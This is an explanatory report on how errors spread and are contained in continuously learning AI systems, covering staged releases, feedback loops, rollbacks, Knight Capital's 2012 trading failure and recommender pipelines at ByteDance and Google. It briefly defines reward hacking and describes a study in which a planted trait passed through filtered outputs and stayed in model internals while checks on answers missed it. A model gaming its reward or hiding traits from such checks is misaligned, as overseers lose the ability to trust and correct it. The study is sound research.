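# How quickly errors spread through AI systems that keep learning, and how firms detect and contain them

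## How an error spreads through a system that keeps learning

Banks, shops, hospitals and websites use automated systems to make more decisions than staff could handle, such as which card payments to block, which video to show next and how many crates of lettuce to order. Many of these systems use a machine-learning model, a program that derives its rules from past data instead of having a programmer write them. Every such model gets some cases wrong. The damage from a mistake depends on how many decisions it affects before someone notices and stops it, and on whether the system keeps changing in the meantime.

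A *learning system* is an automated system whose behaviour changes after it goes into use, because its maker updates it from new data or users' reactions. A *locked model* stays the same until its maker releases a new version. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, draws this distinction for medical software. An algorithm that keeps learning may later give a different output from the one it gave for the same inputs when the agency cleared it, so regulators have to decide whether a product may keep learning at all.

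### Update cycles

The *update cycle* is the time between one version of a model going live and the next. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) measures it by the number of new observations. With daily sales data, a value of 1 means the shop retrains its model daily, and 7 means it retrains weekly. At the other extreme, the shop trains the model once and never retrains it. Retraining after every observation uses the most computing and should, in theory, give the most accurate forecasts.

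Many firms retrain their models on a schedule rather than continuously. Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, attributes this to computing limits and to process, because each new version has to go through validation, approval and deployment, and few organisations can do that continuously. The model stays fixed between updates, so a gap opens between it and what a constantly updated model would have learned. Katz calls this gap "learning debt".

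Makers of chatbots and coding assistants also use feedback from users to build new versions. They turn reactions, such as a thumbs-up or an accepted line of code, into a *reward signal*, the score that determines which outputs a model learns to produce more often. If the score is a poor measure of what the firm wants, the model may learn to raise its score without doing what the firm wants, which is called *reward hacking*. During training the firm saves copies of the model, called *checkpoints*, and it can deploy any of them or go back to one later.

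A firm that updates its system more often can correct a mistake sooner, but the mistake also has more chances each week to get into the training data.

### Repetition

An error can spread by repetition, through a feedback loop, or by inheritance, when a later version keeps a fault from an earlier one. Repetition requires no learning. A faulty model makes the same mistake in every case of the same kind, at every branch and at all hours, whereas a clerk who misunderstands a rule gets only their own files wrong.

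The damage from repetition is easy to count:

> wrong decisions = decisions per day × share handled by the faulty version × added error rate × days to detect and contain

The added error rate is the increase over the previous version's error rate. If the old model got 5% of cases wrong and the new one gets 7% wrong, the added error rate is 2 percentage points. The days at the end of the formula are the *time to detect* plus the *time to contain*. The time to detect runs from the first faulty decision until the firm recognises a fault, and the time to contain runs from then until the last faulty decision goes out.

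Suppose a system makes one million decisions a day, and a new version handles all of them and adds 2 percentage points of error. If the firm takes four days to find and stop the fault, the new version makes 1,000,000 × 1 × 0.02 × 4 = 80,000 extra wrong decisions. If the firm had started the new version on only 1% of the decisions, it would have made 800.

That precaution is a *staged release*, in which the firm gives a new version to a small share of users or decisions first and widens the share only if the results are good. Engineers also call it canarying, after the canaries that miners took underground to detect gas. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of guidance on running large online services, gives the same calculation for a new version that fails on 20% of requests. If that version gets 5% of the traffic, the overall error rate is 1%.

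The figure of 800 is based on the assumption that the firm finds the fault as quickly at 1% as it would at 100%. Google makes the same assumption in its own calculation, but it may not hold. At 1%, the faulty version adds 200 wrong decisions a day to a system that makes a million. This raises the overall error rate by 0.02 percentage points, which nobody watching that rate would notice. Google's remedy is to plot the errors of each version separately. An *A/B test* makes the comparison cleaner. Randomly chosen users get the new version while others keep the old one, so a holiday or a price change affects both groups alike. The number of decisions the firm must check before it can trust the comparison depends on the size of the error it is looking for.

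*Are your SLOs realistic?* (Sachto, 2022), a Google engineer's guide to reliability targets, estimates the harm from outages using the same quantities, plus how often failures happen. Sachto notes that if a monitoring log takes five minutes to process, every alert that relies on it comes five minutes later. For the system that makes a million decisions a day, that delay means about 70 more wrong decisions.

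### Feedback loops

In a *feedback loop*, a model's outputs change the data that later train it or its successor. Feedback loops are common in lending. A lender finds out whether someone repays only if it granted the loan, so if the model wrongly rejects some kind of applicant, the lender never sees evidence of the mistake. If the model wrongly rates a borrower as risky, the lender may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the borrower does default, the prediction is recorded as correct.

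*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts these loops by what the decision changes. It can change who applies, the applicants themselves, the recorded facts about them, the outcome, or which cases reach the training data. Several of these changes can happen at once.

Suppose the million-decision system retrains every night on data distorted by its own faulty outputs, and each retraining increases the added error by 50%. The table compares this growing error with one that stays constant and one that halves every day.

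| Day | Constant error | Error grows by half daily | Error halves daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 (2%) | 20,000 (2%) | 20,000 (2%) |
| 2 | 20,000 (2%) | 30,000 (3%) | 10,000 (1%) |
| 3 | 20,000 (2%) | 45,000 (4.5%) | 5,000 (0.5%) |
| 4 | 20,000 (2%) | 67,500 (6.75%) | 2,500 (0.25%) |
| Total wrong decisions | 80,000 | 162,500 | 37,500 |

Over four days, the growing error produces about twice as many wrong decisions as the constant one. Over eight days, the constant error would produce 160,000 wrong decisions and the growing one about 985,000, so slow detection does far more harm in a loop of this kind. The factor of 1.5 is illustrative, not measured, and a real loop can also shrink an error, as in the last column.

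Whether an error grows or shrinks depends on how strongly the model influences its own data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, works this out for a video site that predicts how long visitors will watch each video and gives the videos with high predictions more prominence. Suppose that watch time depends partly on the quality of the video and partly on the prediction itself:

> average watch time = α × quality + β × prediction

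Each retraining fits the model to watch times that the previous version helped to produce. Unless β is exactly 1, there is one set of predictions that retraining would leave unchanged. The distance between the model's current predictions and that set follows a simple rule:

> gap after retraining = β × gap before retraining

If β is 0.5, the gap halves every round, and if β is 1.5, it grows by half every round, which is the growth in the table. β can also be negative. If a traffic app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers fill the road, and the next version errs in the opposite direction. The error shrinks each round as long as β stays above −1. The match with the table is only approximate, because the gap here is in predictions, and a prediction can change somewhat before it crosses the threshold that changes a decision.

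Earlier theory, which *Performative Prediction* (2023) surveys, guaranteed that retraining would settle only if the model's influence on its data was small enough. Hardt shows that retraining can also settle when the influence is strong. A penalty on large predictions, δ, changes the factor from β to β ÷ (1 + δ). With β at 1.5, a penalty of 1 lowers the factor to 0.75, and the gap shrinks again. However, the predictions can settle at the wrong scale, so that the model ranks the videos correctly but misstates the watch times. This is good enough for a ranking, but a lender who needs the number itself has to recover the scale. Hardt shows that this is possible from two successive retrainings if the strength of the loop stays constant.

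But lending violates another of Hardt's assumptions, that every kind of case keeps appearing in the training data, because applicants whom the lender always rejects don't appear in it.

A feedback loop can also stabilize at a bad outcome. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform of 1,000 users, split almost evenly between a group keen on a certain item and a group less keen. Users who got no recommendation left, and the probability that a newcomer came from either group equaled that group's current share of users. After 10,000 steps, the less keen group had fallen from 504 users to 89, and it stayed at that level. In another of their simulations, the system initially underestimated one group's interest, but users' clicks supplied accurate new evidence, and the loop had almost eliminated the underestimate after 50,000 steps.

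### Inheritance

A fault can persist in later versions of a model when a firm builds the next model on top of the old one or trains it on the old one's outputs. Firms sometimes train on these outputs without knowing it, because they are all over the internet.

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied how biases change when model outputs become training data, using image classification, the labelling of roles in pictures, and text generation. How much a bias grew depended closely on whether the model's outputs resembled random samples from its training data. For example, if 70% of the cooks in the training captions are women, a model that writes "woman" for 70% of cooks preserves that proportion, but one that always writes the most likely answer labels every cook a woman and so raises the proportion in the next training set.

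Filtering the training data may not stop a trait from passing from one model to the next. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a harmless trait through ten generations of a small language model. They trained a copy of the model to favour owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They threw away every output that contained anything except digits and punctuation, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. That copy wrote the numbers for the next one, and so on. When asked to choose an animal, the model trained to favour owls mentioned them in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6% one generation later and was 21.1% by the tenth generation. The original model, without any of this training, did not mention owls in any of 300 answers.

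The filter did not stop the trait, which faded slowly. When the researchers removed the standing instructions that normally precede a user's question, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of their internal activity still showed the trait. A test that checked only the models' answers without those instructions would have missed it.

These rates come from three chains of models. The researchers chose two of them because an unusually large share of their outputs passed the filter. Every generation also started from the same base model and was trained with a method that adjusts few parameters. Other researchers found that the effect disappeared when they retrained the whole model.

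Fresh real data weaken an error inherited from an earlier model. In Hardt's model of repeated training on text, if a tenth of each round's material is real and the rest comes from the latest language model, the gap between the language model's output and real text shrinks by a tenth each round. It shrinks much more slowly if the firm keeps all the old generated text in the training pool.

### Why a fault stays out of sight

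A model can also go wrong even if no one changes it. *Drift* is a change over time in the inputs a model receives, or in how those inputs relate to the right answer. It is often harmless, and it is hard to interpret. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) describes a shop with a model that predicts which customers will leave. Page visits by younger users suddenly drop, which sets off an alert. The alert looks the same whether an advertising campaign has brought in older shoppers, a competitor's sale has changed how younger customers behave, or a change of format has corrupted the incoming data. The firm should wait in the first case, retrain the model in the second, and repair the data pipeline in the third.

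Choosing the wrong response can make things worse. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) points out that retraining on corrupt data fits the model to the corruption.

The most reliable way to check decisions is to compare them with what happened afterwards, but that takes time. *Outcome delay* is the time between a decision and the evidence that shows whether it was right. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives the examples of a bank that confirms a fraud only after a dispute and a borrower who defaults months after getting the loan. Observation windows of 120 days or more are common for fraud models in payment systems, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026). If the firm in the worked example had to wait 120 days for its evidence, it would make 2.4 million wrong decisions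 in the meantime, even without a feedback loop.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows that an alarm can go off late, or not at all, when the outcomes it relies on are delayed. In a simulation of predictions about mental health, the alarm was set to go off once precision, the share of the model's positive predictions that prove right, had dropped by more than 5% from its starting level. With instant outcomes, it went off soon after the decline began. With a one-week delay it lagged by several steps, and with a one-month delay it did not go off within the test's 20 steps.

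A delay in learning outcomes only makes the measured accuracy out of date. But if the firm's decisions determine which outcomes it sees, the measurement is biased however long the firm waits. A lender, for example, can't observe whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

Meanwhile, the firm's dashboards may look fine. The standard ones track response times, uptime and error messages, because engineers designed them for software that fails by crashing or slowing down. A model can approve the wrong loans while responding quickly, staying online and producing no error messages. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) describes these as silent failures, in which the system stays available while the quality of its decisions falls. Measuring accuracy helps, but an average can hide errors in a small group. If a model gets 40% of decisions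 wrong for a group that makes up 5% of customers, those errors add only 2 percentage points to the overall error rate.

There is little evidence on how well monitoring catches such failures in practice. Of 78 publications that presented a monitoring method or tool, Naveed and colleagues found that nine had evaluated it in live production and 45 contained no formal evaluation.

### Rollback, kill switch and retirement

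A *rollback* returns a live system to an earlier version. It is quick because nobody has to understand the fault first. Sachto observes that users care that the service works again, whether or not the underlying bug is fixed. In a learning system, a rollback may not be enough, because the restored model can pick up the same fault at its next retraining if the bad data are still there. Sadeghian and colleagues therefore propose blocking retraining after a rollback due to corrupt data, until the corruption clears or a time limit runs out.

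In their own tests, the system did better on 11 of 13 data streams without the trial stage for new models, and so without any rollback. That comparison penalised one retraining as much as one wrong prediction, which favours policies that retrain at every opportunity. At higher penalties for retraining, their procedure beat three simpler policies on four of the streams.

A *kill switch* immediately stops a system from acting, even if no one knows what caused the fault. A firm can use one when it has no safe earlier version to restore, but people or a simpler rule must then make all the decisions the system was making.

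*Retirement* means permanently removing a model, feature or piece of code from use, so that nothing can call it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, an international standard, lists it as the last stage of an AI system's life. Switching a feature off does not retire it, because a later change can set the code running again as long as it stays in place.

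## Knight Capital, 2012: millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of faulty automated trading. The trading system followed fixed rules that did not change in response to the market. All of the damage came from repeating the same error, so the case shows how fast a mistake can cripple a firm without any retraining or feedback loop.

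The fullest public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, and no court tested them. The size of the loss is not in doubt, because Knight Capital Group (2012) itself reported $461.1 million before tax, including related costs.

### A disused function in the order router

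Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its main systems was a router, which took a customer's order (the "parent"), split it into smaller "child" orders and sent these to exchanges and other trading venues. If a customer wants 1,000 shares, the router might buy 300 in one place and 200 in another, and it has to stop once it has all 1,000.

An old function in the router, called Power Peg, used a counter to add up the shares traded for each parent order, and stopped sending child orders once the total reached the amount the customer wanted. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter earlier in the router's sequence of steps so that another application could use it, and the counter no longer worked with Power Peg. Nobody retested Power Peg, so nobody found out that it would keep sending orders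 indefinitely if it was ever switched on again.

In July 2012 Knight's programmers wrote new router code to replace Power Peg, in preparation for a New York Stock Exchange programme for individual investors' orders that was due to start on 1 August. To switch on the new code, they reused a yes/no marker on each order, called a flag, that had once switched on Power Peg. This was safe only if the new code replaced the old on every server. Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time over several days from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake. The flag now switched on the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

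Knight installed the software gradually, as in a staged release, but the exchange's programme had not started, so the first few days gave no evidence of how any server would handle the new orders.

Knight had stopped using Power Peg but left its code in place. If it had deleted the code in 2003, the eighth server would have had no old function to run, and the technician's mistake would have mattered far less. According to the SEC, retesting Power Peg after the 2005 change could have revealed the missing counter, and a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the incident.

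### What the router did

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg on the orders it received and sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system recorded when customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router. The router therefore kept trading after those orders were filled, which left Knight with the surplus positions.

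Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, or about 19,000 trades per customer order. The trades covered more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. The SEC (2013) reported more than 4 million *orders* in its press release, but its settlement order gives 4 million as the number of completed trades and describes the orders sent by the router only as "millions". Some orders are never filled, so the router may have sent more than 4 million.

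By the time Knight stopped the router, it owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In 74 others it had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned. Spread over the 45 minutes, the loss comes to:

> $460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million per minute

Knight's positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute. The loss depended on the prices at which Knight could close them, and came to roughly 7% of their value. Knight's trading had also moved prices. In 37 stocks, it accounted for more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%, and other investors who traded at those moments got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have.

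Most of the trades stood. The New York Stock Exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks and cancelled trades in six, The Trade reported the next day. A firm that restores its software to an earlier state still cannot undo its trades with other people. On 6 August Knight raised $400 million by issuing preferred shares, according to Knight Capital Group, and within a year it had merged with another trading firm.

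### The warnings

The first sign of trouble came at 8:01, when an internal Knight system began sending automated emails in response to orders that customers had marked for early trading. The emails named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". The system had sent 97 of them to a group of staff by the time the market opened at 9:30.

Nobody acted on the 97 emails, which Knight had not designed as alerts and which staff generally did not read as they came in. The SEC found that the firm could have prevented the losses if its monitoring procedures had covered these messages. That finding may rely a little too much on hindsight. Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier, so an employee who did open one of the emails might have thought "Power Peg disabled" described the intended state. The SEC also does not say how many such emails Knight's staff received on an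 ordinary day, so it is hard to judge how much 97 would have stood out.

Senior staff saw that something was wrong soon after trading began. A large position was building up in an account that held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on this account, and the unwanted positions grew by more than that every second on average that morning. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order.

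Knight's main monitoring tool displayed positions after the trades had gone through. It sent no automatic alerts and did not show the limits, so staff had to know the limits from memory. In heavy trading, it fell behind and showed wrong figures. Staff also could not quickly tell where the position came from, because the account collected trades from several sources.

Knight therefore probably detected the problem soon after the market opened and spent most of the 45 minutes trying to contain it. The firm had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading, which cost Knight an average of $10 million a minute. A kill switch would have let them stop the router before they found the cause. One trading group at Knight had automatic shutdowns that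 stopped certain strategies when losses passed a limit, but the router had nothing comparable.

### A rollback to a faulty state

While looking for the cause, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been working correctly. The code was an obvious thing to suspect because it had just gone into use. But removing it left Power Peg on those servers, and incoming orders with the flag now triggered it there too.

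This raised the share of decisions handled by the faulty version, a term in the exposure formula from the previous section. If the servers divided the orders evenly, the share rose from one eighth to 100%, and new customer orders set off the fault eight times as often. The SEC's account does not give the time of the removal, so readers cannot work out from it how much of the loss the removal caused.

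Power Peg had sat on all eight servers for years without causing trouble because orders did not carry the flag that triggered it. On 1 August, orders did carry that flag, so the old software was no longer harmless when Knight's engineers restored it. A rollback is safe only if the earlier version can handle the system's current inputs, and Knight had never tested whether Power Peg could.

Comparing the servers, as Google recommends comparing versions, would have pointed instead to the one faulty server, since the other seven were filling orders normally. Disconnecting the whole router would have stopped the unintended orders without any comparison, but Knight would have had to turn its customers' orders away or fill them by other means.

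### Limits before an order leaves the firm

Knight also broke a rule that the SEC had written for this kind of accident. Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or similar venue. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains the rule with the example of a malfunctioning program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker takes two minutes to detect the problem, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Less than two years later, Knight's router averaged about 1,500 completed trades a second for 45 minutes.

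The text of the rule, in *§ 240.15c3–5*, of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires controls that reject an order before it reaches the market in these cases:

- The order would take a customer past a pre-set credit limit, or the broker itself past a pre-set limit on its capital at risk.
- The order looks like a mistake, because its price or size is out of bounds or because it appears to duplicate another. The broker must check single orders or orders over a short period.
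- The order would break a trading rule that the broker can comply with only in advance, or involves a security that the customer or broker may not trade.

The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

The software checks a limit of this kind as part of sending each order. It adds the order's value to the firm's existing exposure and rejects the order if the total exceeds the threshold. With a monitor, the exposure keeps growing until someone who knows the limit sees the figure, decides that it is real and finds a way to stop the system. In *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), SEC staff explained that a broker may rely on manual checks only when the entire trade is handled by hand, such as when a floor broker takes an order by telephone and writes it on a paper ticket. If any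 electronic system helps to carry out the trade, the checks must be automatic.

Brokers and other firms raised objections before the SEC adopted the rule. One wanted the limits to count completed trades instead of orders sent. Some trading strategies send many orders but complete few of them, so counting every order at full value greatly overstates the firm's exposure and may block legitimate trading. The SEC insisted on counting orders because a firm can commit itself to a great deal before the first trade is complete. But it let brokers discount orders that were unlikely to go through, provided they kept checking the accuracy of the model behind the discount. Others pointed out that a check for duplicates would sometimes reject orders that were not duplicates, and the SEC gave brokers some flexibility in how they set that check.

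For Knight, whether a limit counted orders or completed trades mattered less than whether it worked automatically. Even a limit on completed trades could have stopped the router within seconds if it had automatically blocked further orders. Knight did have an automatic cap on prices, at 9.5% from the best price on offer, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the opening for the day's first auction, which included the 212. The prices were a lesser fault. The SEC singled out the lack of a check that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. Such a check could have blocked every child order for a customer whose order was already complete.

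The rule had been in force for months when the router failed, and Knight's staff believed the firm complied. They had listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, another Knight system had traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not ask whether others could also send mistaken orders. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule.

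In May 2022, both kinds of control applied to a single mistaken order at Citigroup's London trading business. The cause was a typing mistake rather than a software fault. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) in which the Prudential Regulation Authority, a British financial regulator, fined the firm. The system raised 711 alerts, of which 65 were "hard" blocks and the rest were "soft" blocks, which a trader can override. All the alerts appeared in one pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time, and the trader overrode the soft ones without having to read them all.

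According to the FCA, Citigroup's other British regulator, the bank's controls stopped $255 billion of the order, and the remaining $189 billion went to a program that began selling it in portions. The monitoring teams missed the error. One team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and another team, covering for colleagues on leave, failed to react to 284 alerts about oversized ones. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order after about 15 minutes, by which time the program had sold $1.4 billion of shares. A hard block on an order's total value, which Citigroup's New York desk had but its London desk lacked, would have rejected the whole order.

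An automatic limit also has to be low enough to stop a mistaken order. The London desk had a hard limit of $2 billion for each stock in such an order, and Citigroup later cut it to $250 million. *Market Access Rule*, a guidance page from FINRA, which supervises American brokers, reports that inspectors found firms that set their limits at unreasonable levels and firms that lacked adequate procedures for restoring a limit after raising it for the day. It recommends that brokers regularly test whether their hard blocks work.

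## Google and TikTok: ranking models that train continuously

The models that rank videos and advertisements at Google and at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, train on what users have recently clicked, so they keep changing without an engineer's involvement, whereas Knight's router followed the same rules until an engineer changed its code. In some of these ranking systems, new data, including any errors in them, reach the live model in under an hour.

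### How the loop works

A video app with a continuously trained model repeats these steps all day:

1. A user opens the app. The model scores the candidate videos, and the app shows those with the highest scores.
2. The app logs what it showed, what the user did, and the *features*, which are the facts about the user and the videos that the model used.
3. A program called a joiner matches each action to the features of the request that led to it. Each match is a training example.
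4. Training servers use the new examples to adjust the model's *parameters*, the numbers that determine its scores.
5. The training servers send the changed parameters to the live servers, which use them to rank the next user's videos.

Matching actions to requests is hard because a user who hasn't clicked yet looks the same in the log as one who never will. The advertising and video systems therefore wait before they count a missing click as a refusal. *CS3* (2026), which describes one company's recommendation system, includes such a waiting period before the logs go into training. Huyen (2022) explains in *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*, lecture notes for a Stanford course, that a short wait lets the model learn sooner but records late clicks as refusals. Twitter's advertising team found that most clicks on ads came within five minutes but some came hours later, so a model trained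 with a short wait tends to underestimate how often people click.

The log also contains no evidence about videos that the app didn't show. ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper* gives the example of a system that scores 100 videos and shows the top 10. The other 90 can't get clicks, however good they are. A wrongly low score can therefore go uncorrected, as it can for applicants a lender rejects.

### ByteDance's Monolith

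*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that ByteDance built to run this loop. The paper says the system is used in BytePlus Recommend, a product ByteDance sells to other businesses. It does not mention TikTok, whose ranking may work differently.

ByteDance's models typically take up several terabytes, and the live servers have to keep answering requests while new parameters arrive. Most of each model consists of *sparse* parameters, which are rows of numbers, one for each user, video or other item. Only a small share of the rows change in any short period, so the training servers send just the changed ones, at intervals of minutes. If 100,000 rows change in a minute and each takes up 4 kilobytes, the servers send about 400 megabytes. The *dense* parameters, which all predictions share, change more slowly, so ByteDance sends them once a day, when traffic is lowest. The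 live model therefore combines fresh rows with shared parameters that may be a day old, and ByteDance's engineers noticed no obvious loss of quality.

To test how much frequent updates help, Liu and colleagues used a public set of advertising data covering seven days. They trained a model on the first five days and simulated live use on the last two. They measured how often the model ranked a clicked ad above an unclicked one. Without updates, the model scored about 79.4%. Updating it every five hours raised the score to 79.66%, every hour to 79.78%, and every half hour to 79.80%. Most of the benefit came from updating a few times a day.

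The gain was much larger in a live A/B test on one of ByteDance's advertising models. Over seven days, continuous training improved the same measure by 14% to 18% compared with batch training. The size of such a gain depends on how out of date the batch-trained model is.

ByteDance saves a checkpoint of the training servers only once a day. The engineers had expected to need one more often, but found that they lost almost no quality with daily checkpoints. They explain this with a calculation. Suppose the model is spread over 1,000 servers, each with a 0.01% chance of failing on any given day:

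> 1,000 servers × 0.0001 failures per server per day = 0.1 failures per day, or one every ten days

If the app has 15 million daily users, each server holds the rows for about 15,000 of them. About every ten days, then, ByteDance would lose up to a day's feedback from 15,000 users, or 0.1% of the total. Liu and colleagues consider this acceptable.

The calculation covers machine failure but not training on bad data, which can affect all 1,000 servers at once. Restoring the previous day's checkpoint would then discard up to a day's learning from all 15 million users. If ByteDance took three days to find the fault, it would need a checkpoint at least three days old.

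### Later systems

Later systems work much like Monolith, a design from 2022. *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a music recommender whose live servers receive a new model every ten minutes. Half of users' actions take more than 45 minutes to influence the live model, but 99% influence it within an hour. The delay occurs because the system waits for listening sessions to end before processing the data. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) reports the same ten-minute interval for another recommender, with training data that are usually less than an hour old. The maker of Cursor, a coding assistant, has used data from live use to update a model every few hours.

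Updates this frequent make a staged release difficult. If the music service watched a small group of users for a day before widening a release, it would produce 144 newer versions in the meantime. *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*, an article by the reliability engineers Murphy and Underwood, adds that firms often run several models at once, and that these can influence one another, leaving no stable baseline for comparison. The music service partly addresses this by training candidate models alongside the live one on the same stream of events. It also keeps traffic from test models out of the training data, so that their recommendations don't influence later versions.

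The amount of data to send has also grown. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, report that in one ByteDance system more than 10% of the sparse parameters change within ten minutes. For a 200-terabyte model, sending a tenth of it over a 100-gigabit network takes more than 26 minutes. They propose avoiding this transfer by training small add-ons to the model on the live servers. But each server would then hold some of what the model had recently learned, so a rollback would have to reach all of them.

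Continuous training can damage a model even if every click in the log is correct. *Generative End-to-end Ad Retrieval at Douyin* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in the advertising system of Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video app, which has hundreds of millions of daily users. The system gives each ad a short code, and the model predicts the code of the ad to show. As ads and users' interests change, training can settle on a few codes and leave the rest unused, so the codes no longer distinguish well between ads. Many earlier systems avoided this by freezing the part that assigns the codes, but a frozen part can't adapt to new kinds of ads. Zeng and colleagues instead linked the codes mathematically, so that each update moves all of them, including the unused ones.

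Kuaishou, a Chinese video app whose live-stream advertising system has more than 400 million daily users, uses one model to pick ads and a second to score those choices by estimating how valuable each ad would be. According to *TAGR* (2026), both models train on the same stream of logs. This keeps them equally up to date, but a fault in the logs could mislead both in the same way.

### Fifteen years of outages at Google

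Google has run some of the largest continuously trained systems for longer than most companies. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) studied outages in one of Google's oldest and largest machine-learning pipelines, the chain of programs that collects data, trains models and delivers them to the live servers. They used about 15 years of postmortems, the reports that engineers write after an outage. They classified each outage by whether its cause involved machine learning and whether it involved *distributed* computing, in which many machines share the work.

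Huyen reports that 60 of the 96 outages were not specific to machine learning, which leaves 36 (37.5%) with causes directly related to it. McGlohon, another Google engineer, says in the talk *Demystifying ML in Production* that 30% of outages were "inherent to ML" and 40% were inherent to distributed systems. The two accounts may classify causes slightly differently, but both attribute only a minority of outages to machine learning.

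This is good evidence that firms running such systems need ordinary software engineering at least as much as expertise in models. It is much weaker evidence about how much harm learning-specific faults do, because the study counted outages without weighting them by severity. If each of the 60 ordinary failures lasted two hours and each of the other 36 lasted two days, the 36 would account for 94% of the total hours. These durations are invented, but real ones can differ even more. A ranking failure at Facebook that took months to trace would count as one outage, the same as a crashed server that engineers restarted within the hour.

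People write postmortems only for problems they notice, so the count may also leave out silent failures. Huyen argues that failures specific to machine learning can be more dangerous than the others because they are harder to detect and fix. That seems right, but the counts neither support nor contradict it.

A fault that has nothing to do with machine learning can still produce a badly trained model. Huyen's examples of the 60 include pipelines that joined data from different sources incorrectly. On the podcast Resilience in Action, Underwood, who led Google's reliability work on machine learning, described how this happens. A fraud model might need five sources of data, including whether each payment went through and the customer's history of fraud. If an infrastructure fault cuts off part of those two, the model may learn to predict hardly any fraud, and the bank could find it approving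 stolen cards.

The results may also not apply to newer systems. In *SRE for ML*, a talk about a decade of this work, Underwood (2021) claims that once a model is stable, quality problems often come from stalled pipelines, lack of computing resources or wrong settings. A new model has had less time to become stable. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) classified 156 serious incidents at a large provider of language models. But they studied failures in serving answers to users, so their work does not show how often continuous training goes wrong.

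### What a rollback has to restore

In ordinary software, engineers can often undo a bad release by restoring the old code. Murphy and Underwood point out that a machine-learning system's behaviour depends on its code, model and data together, which makes it hard to decide what to restore. In a continuously trained system, the firm may have to restore the parameters, data pipeline and feature definitions, and it has to decide what to do with the logs from the faulty period.

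A firm with a design like Monolith's keeps its model's parameters in at least two places, the training servers and the live servers, and has to restore both after an error. If it restored only the live servers, the training servers would send them the faulty parameters again, row by row, within minutes. Restoring only the training servers would leave some faulty rows on the live servers, because the training servers send only the rows that have changed in training. The faulty row of a user who hasn't opened the app lately would stay there until that user came back. Yu and colleagues calculate that sending a complete 200-terabyte model over a 100-gigabit network takes more than four hours, so a firm that wants to roll back quickly needs to keep an earlier copy close to the live servers.

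Before training resumes, the firm has to repair any fault in the data pipeline and choose where in the log to continue from. Monolith can store its training examples as well as stream them, so the firm can go back and train on the good data collected between the last checkpoint and the start of the fault.

Each version of a model also needs the feature definitions it trained with. If engineers had changed "time since last visit" from days to hours shortly before the fault, the restored model would read 48 hours as 48 days and treat a regular user as one who had left. As at Knight, the old version would fail on the new inputs. The music service reduces this risk by using the same feature software in training and live use, and by logging how much of the user's history was available at each request.

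Finally, the firm has to set aside the logs that the faulty model influenced, which it can do only if the logs record which version handled each request. The music service's filter for excluding test models could also exclude a faulty version. But the restored model then misses some recent data. If part of the traffic stayed on an unaffected version, the firm can still train on the logs from those users.

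Catching up after a rollback can take longer than the fault itself, because new data keep arriving while the servers work through the old:

> hours to catch up = hours of backlog ÷ (processing speed − 1)

Here a processing speed of 1 means the servers only just keep pace with new data. On the podcast, Underwood said an eight-hour outage might take from 16 to 200 hours to make up. By this formula, 16 hours corresponds to a speed of 1.5, and 200 hours to a speed of 1.04. Adding machines helps only up to a point, because if too many train at once, they work from outdated copies of the model, correct the same error several times and overshoot the right value.

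### A rollback undone by the logs

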